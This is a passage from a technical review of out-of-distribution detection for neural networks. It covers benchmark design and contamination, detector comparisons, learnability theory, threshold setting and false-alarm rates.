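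Yu and colleagues did not test ensembles or detectors that examine the composition directly. Such detectors look promising because simple rules about the formula or crystal symmetry define all 15 divisions. If a developer knows that the training data contain no halides, the software can check the formula for fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine without using the network.

### Which detectors carry over

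Output scores transfer worst to these kinds of data. They did poorly on most of the medical tests, worked on text mainly after fine-tuning, and have no useful meaning when a model predicts a single number. Feature distances did better on medical images and text but failed on materials data. ViM came closest to working on both medical images and photographs, with an average near-OOD AUROC of 0.807 in the medical benchmark and 0.721 on ImageNet-1K. However, its residual alone was almost useless on materials data.

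Pretraining may explain part of this pattern. Gutbrod and colleagues started their medical classifiers from networks pretrained on ImageNet or on videos, and LLaMA had learned from a huge collection of text. Features learned this way can keep distinctions that the final task does not need. The materials networks learned from one property at a time, so they were less likely to retain other information. None of these studies isolated the effect of pretraining. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest instead that the medical results arise because medical images vary less than photographs and usually have fewer classes.

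Disagreement between networks can be used without a list of classes, including for regression, and it worked very well on the liver scans. But neither of the two large benchmarks, *OpenMIBOOD* and *MOOD*, tested ensembles of separately trained networks. *OpenMIBOOD* did test Monte Carlo dropout, which had an average near-OOD AUROC of only 0.530.

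## How well detectors do on image benchmarks

A fair comparison of two detectors needs the same images, the same classifier and the same rules for tuning. Published comparisons have rarely met this standard. Zhang and colleagues looked at the datasets used in more than 100 papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition and found no consistent pattern. They built OpenOOD v1.5 to make comparisons consistent. It covers detectors that work with an image classifier and leaves out generative models, which had not yet been shown to work well on datasets as large as ImageNet.

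### What a benchmark contains

The ImageNet-1K part of OpenOOD v1.5 has four sets of images besides the classifier's training data.

| Set | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| ID test | 45,000 ImageNet-1K photographs that the classifier did not train on |
| Near-OOD test | SSB-hard (49,000 images in 980 classes) and NINCO (5,879 images in 64 classes) |
| Far-OOD test | iNaturalist (plants), Textures (surface patterns) and OpenImage-O (varied photographs) |
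| Tuning | 5,000 other ImageNet-1K photographs and 1,763 other OpenImage-O images |

The OOD images used to tune a detector's settings come from the same collection as one of the far-OOD tests, so a setting that happens to suit that collection gains a small advantage.

Small mistakes in building a test can make it far too easy. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, implemented over 30 methods, but its training outliers shared classes with its OOD tests. Zhang and colleagues removed this overlap and dropped two older OOD datasets because a detector can succeed on them by recognising obvious artefacts in the images.

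### Known objects in the OOD images

An OOD test set should contain none of the classes the classifier was trained on. This is hard to guarantee for ImageNet-1K, whose 1,000 classes cover much of what people photograph. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random images from each of twelve OOD datasets and counted those that showed an ImageNet-1K class.

| OOD dataset | Images showing a known class | Role in OpenOOD v1.5 for ImageNet-1K |
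| --- | --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% | None |
| Species | 57.0% | None |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | Near-OOD |
| Textures | 25.6% | Far-OOD |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | Far-OOD |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | Far-OOD |

Some of the overlap comes from similar class labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1K. The rest comes from other objects in the pictures, such as an aeroplane in a photograph labelled "sky" or a zebra in one labelled "striped".

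This contamination puts a ceiling on the scores. Suppose a perfect detector ranks every truly OOD image in SSB-hard above every ID image, and treats the images with known objects like any other ID images. It gets an AUROC of 1 on the first group and 0.5 on the second, which gives

0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5 ≈ 0.79

A detector can exceed such a ceiling only by flagging known objects. ViM did this when it scored 0.989 on textures with the BiT network. Its developers had removed four texture classes that match ImageNet classes, but about 20% of the remaining images still show known objects, so the ceiling is about 0.90. ViM must have ranked most of those images as unfamiliar, and the test rewarded it. (A close-up of stripes may look little like a typical photograph of a zebra, so some of these rejections are understandable.)

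Contamination can also penalise a better classifier. One OOD photograph shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, an ImageNet-1K class, with enough confidence that its detector accepted the image, and the test counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so its detector rejected the image, which was counted as correct. Contaminated images made the better detector's lead look smaller than it was. When the researchers removed them from their Species sample, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance.

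### Two cleaned test sets

*In or Out?* proposes a replacement called NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". The three researchers inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's five best guesses displayed to remind them of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They removed an image if an object from any of these classes was even partly visible or if they were unsure. They also applied the class definitions strictly. For example, they left out the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet's label includes the plain word "orangutan", even though the label also names a different species.

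Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD* to provide new classes without changing the style of the photographs. They drew the images from ImageNet-21K, which includes ImageNet-1K. They first removed every class that contains an ImageNet-1K class or belongs to one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They then removed all living things, because the label hierarchy is unreliable there ("herbivore" has no link to "cattle"). They spent another 20 hours removing classes that people confuse by eye, such as viola and violin, and 6 hours reviewing the images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

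The two sets complement each other, since more than half of NINCO's classes are species and ImageNet-OOD has none. *In or Out?* tested eleven detectors on NINCO, and many did not consistently outperform maximum softmax probability. Similarly, Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 network designs and found that the newer ones improved very little on maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-OOD. Both sets exclude ambiguous images, which a deployed camera will still record.

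### Results on OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods and combinations on ImageNet-1K. The table gives AUROC (near-OOD / far-OOD) for some of the post-hoc detectors, with a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 for the smaller datasets. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
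| Energy | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.825 / 0.909 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.619 / 0.747 | 0.554 / 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.826 / 0.881 | 0.770 / 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 / 0.935 | 0.787 / 0.913 | 0.721 / 0.927 |
| ReAct | 0.871 / 0.904 | 0.819 / 0.923 | 0.774 / 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.824 / 0.939 | 0.782 / 0.957 |

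No detector is best on every benchmark. Of these eight, ASH is the worst on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet-1K. Nearest neighbours do very well on CIFAR-10 but fall below the softmax baseline on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K.

Detectors have also improved more on far-OOD images than on near-OOD images. For ImageNet-1K, ASH closes 71% of the gap between the baseline's AUROC and a perfect score on far-OOD images, but only 9% on near-OOD images. Contamination accounts for part of the difference, because SSB-hard makes up half of the near-OOD average and has an AUROC ceiling of about 0.79. Zhang and colleagues add that most researchers designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

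How much a change to training helped depended on the dataset. LogitNorm, which stops the network from lowering its training loss by enlarging the logits, reached 0.923 / 0.967 on CIFAR-10, well above any detector in the table, but only 0.746 / 0.915 on ImageNet-1K. Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its images, was more useful there. AugMix, an augmentation method not designed for OOD detection, raised ASH's scores to 0.822 / 0.961 and the classifier's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%.

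The project also runs a public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), with one ranking for each of four standard benchmarks and two for the full-spectrum tests described below. Its only dated news item is the launch in June 2023, so a high rank is weak evidence that a method is still among the best.

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) used the same framework to compare its own detector with 15 others on four ImageNet networks, averaging near-OOD and far-OOD results. The best detector depended on the network. SCALE came first on a ResNet-50, GEN on a RegNet (another convolutional network), and CADRef on the two transformers. SCALE's AUROC fell from 0.889 on the ResNet-50 to 0.670 on one of the transformers.

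### Full-spectrum testing

These benchmarks test whether a detector rejects new classes, but all their ID images look like the training data, so a detector that also rejects every foggy photograph would score no worse. *Full-spectrum* testing adds images of known classes with a changed appearance, such as a dog in fog, and counts them as ID. The detector has to accept these images and still reject new classes, such as a new kind of animal.

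OpenOOD v1.5 takes the changed images from three datasets. ImageNet-C has artificial noise, blur, weather and other corruptions, ImageNet-R has paintings, sketches and other renderings, and ImageNet-V2 has new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals. On ImageNet-1K, adding these images lowered the AUROC of maximum softmax probability from 0.760 to 0.608 for near-OOD images and from 0.852 to 0.723 for far-OOD images. Most other methods lost more than 0.10 on near-OOD images.

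The averages hide how badly the changed images did on their own. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images and ImageNet-V2 has 10,000, and Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 from ImageNet-C, so 50,000 of the 95,000 ID images are changed ones. The overall AUROC is the weighted average of the AUROCs for the two parts. For the changed images alone, the near-OOD figure is therefore

(95 × 0.608 − 45 × 0.760) / 50 ≈ 0.47

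In other words, the baseline ranks a known object with a changed appearance as slightly more unfamiliar than a new class.

MOS had the smallest drop, from 0.729 to 0.662. It sorts the classes into groups and classifies an image within each group, which requires retraining the network. The best near-OOD result, 0.697, came from combining AugMix with SHE, which compares an input's features with a stored pattern for each class.

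Newer detectors do not solve the problem and may make it worse. Yang and colleagues compared ImageNet-R, which contains renderings of known classes, with ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of new ones. They used a separate network to measure how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet-1K photograph. At equal distances, the newer detectors flagged the renderings more readily than the photographs. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's prediction unchanged, but ViM and ReAct rated the zoomed image as much less familiar.

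It is debatable whether a detector should accept all these images. The classifier's accuracy was 54.4% on the full-spectrum ID set, and the same kind of calculation gives about 35% for the changed images alone. Full-spectrum testing penalises a detector for rejecting any of the changed images, even those the classifier would mislabel.

### Small changes in appearance

Some users want the opposite, a warning when the appearance of the inputs changes. A hospital might want to know that a scanner has drifted before the model's predictions become unreliable. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well existing detectors do this with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The table gives AUROC for separating each dataset from ordinary ImageNet photographs. The GenImage dataset contains pictures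 of ImageNet classes made by image generators.

| Detector | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | 0.575 | 0.592 | 0.747 | 0.670 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.583 | 0.595 | 0.750 | 0.860 |
| ViM | 0.579 | 0.560 | 0.763 | 0.871 |
| ASH | 0.543 | 0.504 | 0.501 | 0.725 |
| DisCoPatch | 0.906 | 0.929 | 0.777 | 0.720 |

None of the 14 post-hoc detectors exceeded 0.61 on the two small shifts, ImageNet-V2 and GenImage. Feature-based detectors did much better on the renderings, which fits the result from ImageNet-OOD. The low scores on ImageNet-V2 are desirable under full-spectrum rules, where the detector is supposed to accept those photographs, but not for someone who wants early warning of drift.

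DisCoPatch shows that the small shifts are detectable, but it trains on labelled examples of both ordinary and shifted images, which a developer may not have. Gabetni and colleagues propose a method that needs only ordinary images and an unlabelled pool of ordinary and shifted ones. It reached an average AUROC of 0.979 on the two small shifts when half of the pool was shifted. It did much worse on kinds of shift absent from the pool, averaging between 0.64 and 0.81 depending on which shift it had learned from. The method also uses features from the middle of the network. The last layers are more specialised for separating classes and may discard small differences in appearance, which would help explain why the standard detectors miss small shifts.

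### One network design, 56 ways of training it

A benchmark score describes a detector paired with one particular network. Krumpl and colleagues showed how much the pairing matters by testing 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s. They used eight OOD datasets: the five that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet-1K, two of small grey images (handwritten digits and clothing), and one of artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor faults.

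AUROC rose with accuracy up to the standard model's 76.19% (rank correlation 0.38) and fell above it (−0.082). The decline is real but very slight, with accuracy accounting for less than 1% of the variation in AUROC rank. The safer conclusion is that a more accurate ResNet-50 is not necessarily a better basis for detection. Most of the low-accuracy networks were trained to resist deliberately altered images, so the rise may not hold for networks that are inaccurate for other reasons.

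The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. Which detector was paired with which network explained another 21%, far more than the detector or the network did alone. Without the near-OOD datasets, on which most detectors struggle, the pairing explained 33%.

SCALE had the best average rank across the 56 networks (5.2 out of 21), but its results varied widely. SCALE, ASH and ReAct all did best or nearly best on the standard network, probably because researchers developed them on it. GRAM and fDBD were the most stable of the strong detectors. On average, their AUROC was only 1.7 and 2.2 points lower, respectively, than on the standard network. GRAM checks whether features at many layers occur together in the usual way, and fDBD measures how far the features are from the boundaries between classes.

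GRAM's second place is surprising, because Zhang and colleagues measured its AUROC with a standard ResNet-50 at only 0.617 on near-OOD images and 0.797 on far-OOD images. The digits, clothing and artificial images may have raised its rank, and the two studies may also have set GRAM up differently. A developer who expects near-OOD inputs should test GRAM on them before relying on its stability.

Krumpl and colleagues also found that the softmax baseline was much better at separating OOD images from ID images that the network had classified correctly (AUROC 0.907) than from misclassified ones (0.677). For nearest neighbours the two figures were 0.891 and 0.840, and for GRAM they were both 0.897. The newer detectors did better in this study because they accepted more of the ID images that the classifier got wrong. Yang and colleagues likewise attribute the gains on earlier benchmarks to the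 treatment of misclassified ID images, not to better recognition of new classes.

Krumpl and colleagues recommend the methods that lead the benchmarks for networks with standard training. For heavily regularised networks, they prefer detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis distance. A smaller check on vision transformers supported their main findings, but the detailed results apply only to ResNet-50s.

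### Deliberately altered images

An attacker can make a classifier give a wrong answer by changing an image's pixels slightly, often too little for a person to notice. The image still shows a known class, and a given detector's score for it may look normal. TriScore therefore combines three signals: a version of the energy score, an estimate of how easily the prediction would change, and a check on whether flipping or slightly cropping the image alters the class probabilities. It gives the most weight to the signal that is most unusual compared with its values on ID images.

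Gursoy and Mansard tested TriScore and 15 other detectors on images altered in ten ways. TriScore had the highest average AUROC on all four networks, but it reached only 62% to 72% and led the next best detector by 0.5 to 1.7 points. Nearest neighbours, ViM and CADRef scored 26 to 28 points lower on the altered images than on ordinary OOD images. On ordinary OOD images, seven of the other detectors beat TriScore. TriScore needs three forward passes and three partial backward passes for each image.

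The alterations in this test were *non-adaptive*, meaning they were designed to target only the classifier. Gursoy and Mansard report that TriScore does not withstand alterations designed with the detector in mind. TriScore's results on this test are therefore weak evidence of safety against an adversary who knows which detector is in use.

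## Whether training data alone can reveal the unfamiliar

Two photographs almost never match pixel for pixel, so a detector built only from ID data would reject almost every new ID image if it accepted only exact copies of its training images. If it accepts more than those copies, it will probably also accept some region outside the ID distribution. Some OOD distribution lies entirely inside that region, and the detector will miss every input from it. The detector could avoid this only if the region it accepts ended exactly where the ID distribution does, and a finite training set is not enough to determine that boundary.

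### Every score has a blind spot

Unlimited training data would not solve the problem. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that even a detector that knows the exact ID distribution does no better than guessing against some OOD distributions. An OOD score is a single number, so different inputs can share a score, and an OOD distribution can therefore differ from the ID distribution yet produce exactly the same distribution of scores.

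Suppose ID inputs have two features and form a round Gaussian cloud centred on (0, 0). Scoring by density then ranks inputs by their distance from the centre. If every input is moved onto the diagonal line without changing its distance, so that (3, 1) becomes (2.24, 2.24), the inputs all lie on one line but their scores have the same distribution as before. The AUROC for separating the moved inputs from the originals is therefore 0.5. A typicality test also fails, because it uses only the density.

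The theorem requires that, over a non-negligible range of scores, different inputs can have the same score. In practice, any score that reduces a 3,072-value image to one number meets this condition.

A developer can move the blind spot by choosing another score but can't remove it. For example, S(x) = −|x₁ − x₂| detects the line because it is 0 for every input on the diagonal and negative for practically every ID input, which separates them perfectly. But it gives (100, −100) a score of −200, which makes that distant input look very familiar.

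If ID and OOD inputs never overlap, an exact model of the ID data would allow perfect detection, because it would give every OOD input a density of zero. However, an almost exact model may still fail. Suppose there are a million equally likely ID images and 100 OOD images, and the model wrongly moves 0.01% of the total probability to the OOD images, divided equally among them. Each OOD image then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each ID image. The model would generate an OOD image only once in 10,000 attempts, and its average log-likelihood on ID data would fall by just 0.0001. Yet it would rank every OOD image as more familiar than every ID image.

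### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whole collections of possible ID and OOD distributions. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough ID examples, gets close to the lowest achievable error for every pair in the collection. The error is

(1 − α) × error on ID inputs + α × error on OOD inputs

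where α is the share of inputs that are OOD.

If the collection contains every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all the available detectors divide inputs into ID and OOD in the same way. This is because the two distributions can overlap. If both can produce the same blurred sign, accepting it is right only when OOD inputs are rare, and ID data contain no information about how common they are.

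Even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable if the available detectors have a finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is), every input is rejected by at least one of them, and there is no limit on how many different inputs they can accept. Neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension.

Fang and colleagues also found cases where learning is possible:

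- **The number of possible inputs is finite.** If there is also no overlap, fully connected networks of sufficient size can learn detection, including through softmax and energy scores. (This assumes that rejecting an ID input costs at least as much as giving it the wrong known label.) Digital images satisfy the condition, but a CIFAR-10 image has about 10^7,398 possible versions. An algorithm could meet the definition by memorising ID inputs until it had seen nearly all of them, so the result promises little for realistic amounts of data.
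- **The number of possible ID distributions is finite.** If the input space is also bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatible detector exists for each ID distribution. This detector has to come close to the lowest possible error on the ID inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them.
- **Inputs cannot concentrate too densely.** This excludes OOD distributions that fit inside an arbitrarily small accepted region. The result also needs a bounded space, a limit on the detectors' complexity, and at least one available detector that makes no errors.

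They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), adapts the theory to the usual evaluation metrics. It again proves several impossibility theorems, but some of their conditions may not hold in practice.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxed the definition by letting the number of training examples needed depend on the unknown distribution, so a developer may not know in advance how many are enough. Every result in the table assumes that ID and OOD inputs do not overlap.

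| Further assumption | Learnable? | Can a developer know in advance how much data is enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates ID and OOD inputs | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum width |
| The ID or OOD density changes smoothly, within a known limit | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum width |
| The ID region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | Not with two or more dimensions | No |
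| The ID region is convex and its distribution has a density | Yes | Not in general |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the family of detectors contains a perfect one and is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. The counterexample uses a very simple family, in which each detector rejects a single number between 0 and 1 and accepts all the others. Without further assumptions, and with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, every learning algorithm has an error of at least 25% on some pair of distributions.

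If the gap τ is known, the detector can accept every input within a distance τ of a training example, much as a nearest-neighbour detector does. It never accepts an OOD input, and the accepted region gradually fills the ID region as the training set grows. But this may take an enormous number of examples. If the ID region is a cube with sides of length 10τ, covering it takes at least 32 examples in two dimensions and about 4 billion in ten. Real features do not fill a cube, which may be why nearest-neighbour detectors work.

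The smoothness result is more relevant to near-OOD inputs because it does not require a gap between the ID and OOD distributions. If the two distributions do not overlap and the ID density is continuous, few ID inputs lie close to the boundary with the OOD region. The detector can then reject inputs in sparse areas while rejecting few ID inputs. With or without a gap, no amount of ID data can confirm that OOD inputs will never overlap with the ID distribution.

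### Doubt about a label and distance between features

These theorems concern the best that any algorithm could do, while Li and colleagues criticise the detectors used in practice. Output scores measure doubt about which known label is correct, and feature scores measure distance in a space that training has shaped to separate the known classes. In their view, neither measures whether an input came from a different distribution, and small changes to the formulas will not fix this.

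Their simplest test used a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified 95% of its test images correctly. The Mahalanobis distance detected images of dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks does not require any feature that separates cats from dogs. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it did real trucks.

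Training on two or three classes does little to make a classifier learn varied features, so the tests on ImageNet-1K are more informative. Li and colleagues tested output scores on 14 models and three OOD datasets. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for maximum softmax probability and over 60% for the maximum logit, energy and entropy. Individual results ranged from about 31% for a vision transformer on textures to about 86% for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-OOD.

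ID images can also look unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so their labels are uncertain even though the images are plainly ID. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, output scores distinguished the two sets with an AUROC of around 0.6.

Some of the other examples are weaker. Output scores were close to chance on textures labelled "striped", but at least one of these images shows a zebra, which is a known class. In a text test, a model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A detector using output scores accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions, which is no better than random scoring. But the same three labels apply to these pairs, so this is a covariate shift, and accepting them may be correct.

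### What a better formula could recover

To find out how much a better scoring formula could improve detection, Li and colleagues trained an *oracle*, a linear classifier like the probe in the materials benchmark, on labelled ID and OOD features. The oracle could not fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets. The researchers call the gap between its AUROC and a perfect score irreducible error.

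This error shrinks slowly as models grow. It was still over 5% on ImageNet-OOD for the largest DINOv2 model, which was trained on internet-scale data. The error may not be strictly irreducible, because a nonlinear classifier or features from earlier layers might separate more of the images. The oracle also did much better than the best existing detector, so detectors could still improve considerably.

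Much of that room comes from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, then kept whichever number of them (32, 64, 128 or 256) worked best for the Mahalanobis distance. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four ImageNet classifiers. However, a developer can't make this selection without OOD data. As in the example with two features, the selection can also move the blind spot. For one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it significantly worse on textures and iNaturalist.

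### Outliers and ensembles

Li and colleagues also tested outlier exposure on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using OpenOOD's 597 outlier classes. It improved detection of new classes on most datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. The accuracy drop of over 10% mentioned earlier occurred under covariate shift, on two other photograph collections and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Training the network to be uncertain about unfamiliar pictures apparently also made it worse at recognising known objects in unusual pictures. The test used one network design and one set of outliers, so the size of the loss may differ with others.

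Giving outliers their own class had a similar limitation. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines learned its outlier class from cups and skyscrapers. It then detected bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

One objection to ensembles and Bayesian methods is that the model uncertainty they rely on shrinks as ID data accumulate, because more data leave fewer plausible settings of the weights. With unlimited data this uncertainty would vanish, although OOD inputs would still exist. In an experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.

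That experiment kept a network's features fixed and estimated the uncertainty in a single linear layer on top of them, rather than using an ensemble. Enough ID data can determine all of that layer's weights, and therefore its output on every input. In a full deep network, many settings of the weights may agree on all ID inputs and still disagree elsewhere, so the signal need not vanish. The objection is convincing for the last layer but unproven for ensembles of separately trained networks, which did well at finding failed liver outlines.

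### How much the replies rescue

The impossibility theorems only rule out a guarantee against every possible OOD input, and real OOD inputs are not arbitrary. A car's camera will capture foreign signs and advertisements, but it is unlikely to capture images whose scores exactly match the ID scores unless an attacker designs them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks have "certain good properties". This is a good reply to the theorems but not to the experiment with dogs, because dogs are ordinary inputs.

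Pretraining is a better answer to that experiment, since a network that has learned from varied images is more likely to have features that separate dogs from cats. Li and colleagues agree that it generally helps. On ImageNet-OOD, maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 model and 77.4% with an ordinary ResNet-50. But AUROC rose sharply for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the ImageNet-OOD classes, so part of the benefit may not carry over to truly new inputs.

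Developers can also name the likely threats, at least when the application is narrow. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue that any analysis of a detector has to specify the relevant OOD distributions. If the developer specifies one correctly, the likelihood ratio is the best possible test against it. For example, the makers of a European sign reader could collect Chinese signs, advertisements and pictures from dirty cameras. Li and colleagues accept that an outlier class can work when the training outliers represent those the system will meet in use, but they consider this unrealistic for driving, where the unfamiliar object is different each time. Both positions are reasonable, because a camera that inspects one part on a factory line faces far fewer threats than a car on a public road.

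Li and colleagues go too far when they call the whole approach fundamentally flawed. They want methods that estimate the probability that an input is OOD, but this probability depends on the ratio of the input's likelihoods under the OOD and ID distributions, and ID data contain no information about the OOD likelihood. Their proposal therefore needs assumptions about OOD inputs, just as existing detectors do. Label uncertainty and feature distance are imperfect substitutes for this ratio, but they can still be useful where tests show that they track it.

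Their narrower criticism holds up well. A detector that works on one kind of OOD input may fail on another, and a classifier with few classes may lack the features that any detection formula would need. Such failures also occur outside toy examples, as when a surgical-instrument classifier confidently labelled unfamiliar tools as graspers. Developers can measure how often a detector catches a threat that they can name and sample. For other threats, tests on varied OOD data give some indication, but training data alone can't guarantee detection.

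## Thresholds, false alarms and the standard metrics

A deployed detector has to accept or reject each input as it arrives, so the developer must choose a threshold in advance, usually without examples of the OOD inputs the system will meet. Benchmark metrics either need no threshold, as with AUROC, or use one chosen to suit comparisons between detectors. A detector with excellent benchmark results can therefore still raise too many or too few alarms in operation.

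### Setting the threshold on ID data

The usual procedure needs only ID inputs that were not used in training. The developer computes their scores, decides what share of ID inputs it is acceptable to reject (the *false-alarm rate*) and sets the threshold so that this share of the scores lies above it. With 10,000 held-out images and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold goes just below the 500th highest score.

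Training inputs are a poor substitute for held-out ones when setting thresholds. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) set thresholds on training data for a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the rate on new ID data averaged 19.4% over 96 settings with images, text and documents. Thresholds set on held-out ID data gave 10.0%.

This procedure does not control the *detection rate*, the share of OOD inputs rejected. As *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out, ID data are enough to select a tolerable false-alarm rate, but trading false alarms against missed detections also requires OOD data. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reports that with CIFAR-10 as ID data, a threshold that keeps 95% of ID images misses between 32% and 91% of the OOD images in OpenOOD.

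### What AUROC hides

AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, most of which are too high for practical use. *Online Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2020) gives 10% as an example of the highest acceptable rate. With that limit, 90% of the range that AUROC averages over is unacceptable.

Suppose detector A gives 60% of OOD inputs higher scores than any ID input, and its scores for the other 40% are distributed like those of ID inputs. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. Detector B's scores for OOD inputs are distributed like those of the highest-scoring 40% of ID inputs, which also gives an AUROC of 0.80. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, A catches 60.4% of OOD inputs and B catches 2.5%. At 40%, A catches 76% and B catches all of them. A is far better for almost any real system, even though the two detectors have the same AUROC.

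Real detectors also behave very differently at a fixed threshold. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN and SNGP, a network designed to preserve distances between inputs, with CIFAR-10 as ID data. They set one threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on ID data, and another at the point where false alarms and missed detections were equally common with CIFAR-100 as OOD data. They then applied both thresholds to other OOD datasets.

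| Detector and OOD data | AUROC | OOD accepted, threshold from ID data | OOD accepted, threshold from CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ODIN, Tiny ImageNet | 0.991 | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| ODIN, LSUN (scenes) | 0.979 | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| ODIN, house numbers | 0.899 | 50.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP, Tiny ImageNet | 0.974 | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| SNGP, LSUN (scenes) | 0.991 | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| SNGP, house numbers | 0.991 | 5.0% | 0.8% |

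ODIN's AUROC on house numbers is close to what Hendrycks and Gimpel called excellent, yet ODIN missed half of these images at the ID threshold. The CIFAR-100 threshold reduced the misses but raised the false-alarm rate to 19.6% for ODIN and 16.2% for SNGP.

The reversed version of FPR95 can hide this problem because its threshold depends on the OOD images, so it changes with each test dataset. A deployed system uses one threshold for every input, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend testing detectors the same way.

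Raising a monitor's *recall*, the share of target events it catches, can greatly increase its false-alarm rate. *TRIM* (2026) presents a monitor for a 3D object detector. The strongest version of the monitor had a false-alarm rate of 23.9% at 50% recall, 64.2% at 90% and 75.9% at 95%. At 99% recall, every version had a false-alarm rate of at least 91.9%.

### An hour of video

When OOD inputs are rare, a false-alarm rate of 5% can produce far more false alarms than true ones. A camera at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If one frame in 10,000 is OOD, about 11 of these are OOD. A detector with a 70% detection rate then raises about 8 true alarms an hour, along with about 5,400 false ones from 5% of the ID frames, so only 0.14% of its alarms are correct.

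In general, if π is the share of inputs that are OOD, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

| OOD frames | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms per hour | True alarms per hour | Alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 70% | 5,399 | 7.6 | 0.14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 100% | 5,399 | 10.8 | 0.20% |
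| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 70% | 1,080 | 7.6 | 0.70% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 70% | 108 | 7.6 | 6.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 70% | 10.8 | 7.6 | 41% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 70% | 5,346 | 756 | 12% |
| 1 in 2 | 5% | 70% | 2,700 | 37,800 | 93% |

Perfect detection barely helps, because nearly all the alarms come from ID frames. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps much more, but the table overstates the benefit because it holds the detection rate at 70%. In practice, raising the threshold lowers both rates.

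The last row has equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, a mix closer to that of a typical benchmark. With that mix, the same detector at the same threshold is right 93% of the time. AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on the mix, so a developer could not tell from either metric that there would be 5,400 false alarms.

### Merging consecutive frames

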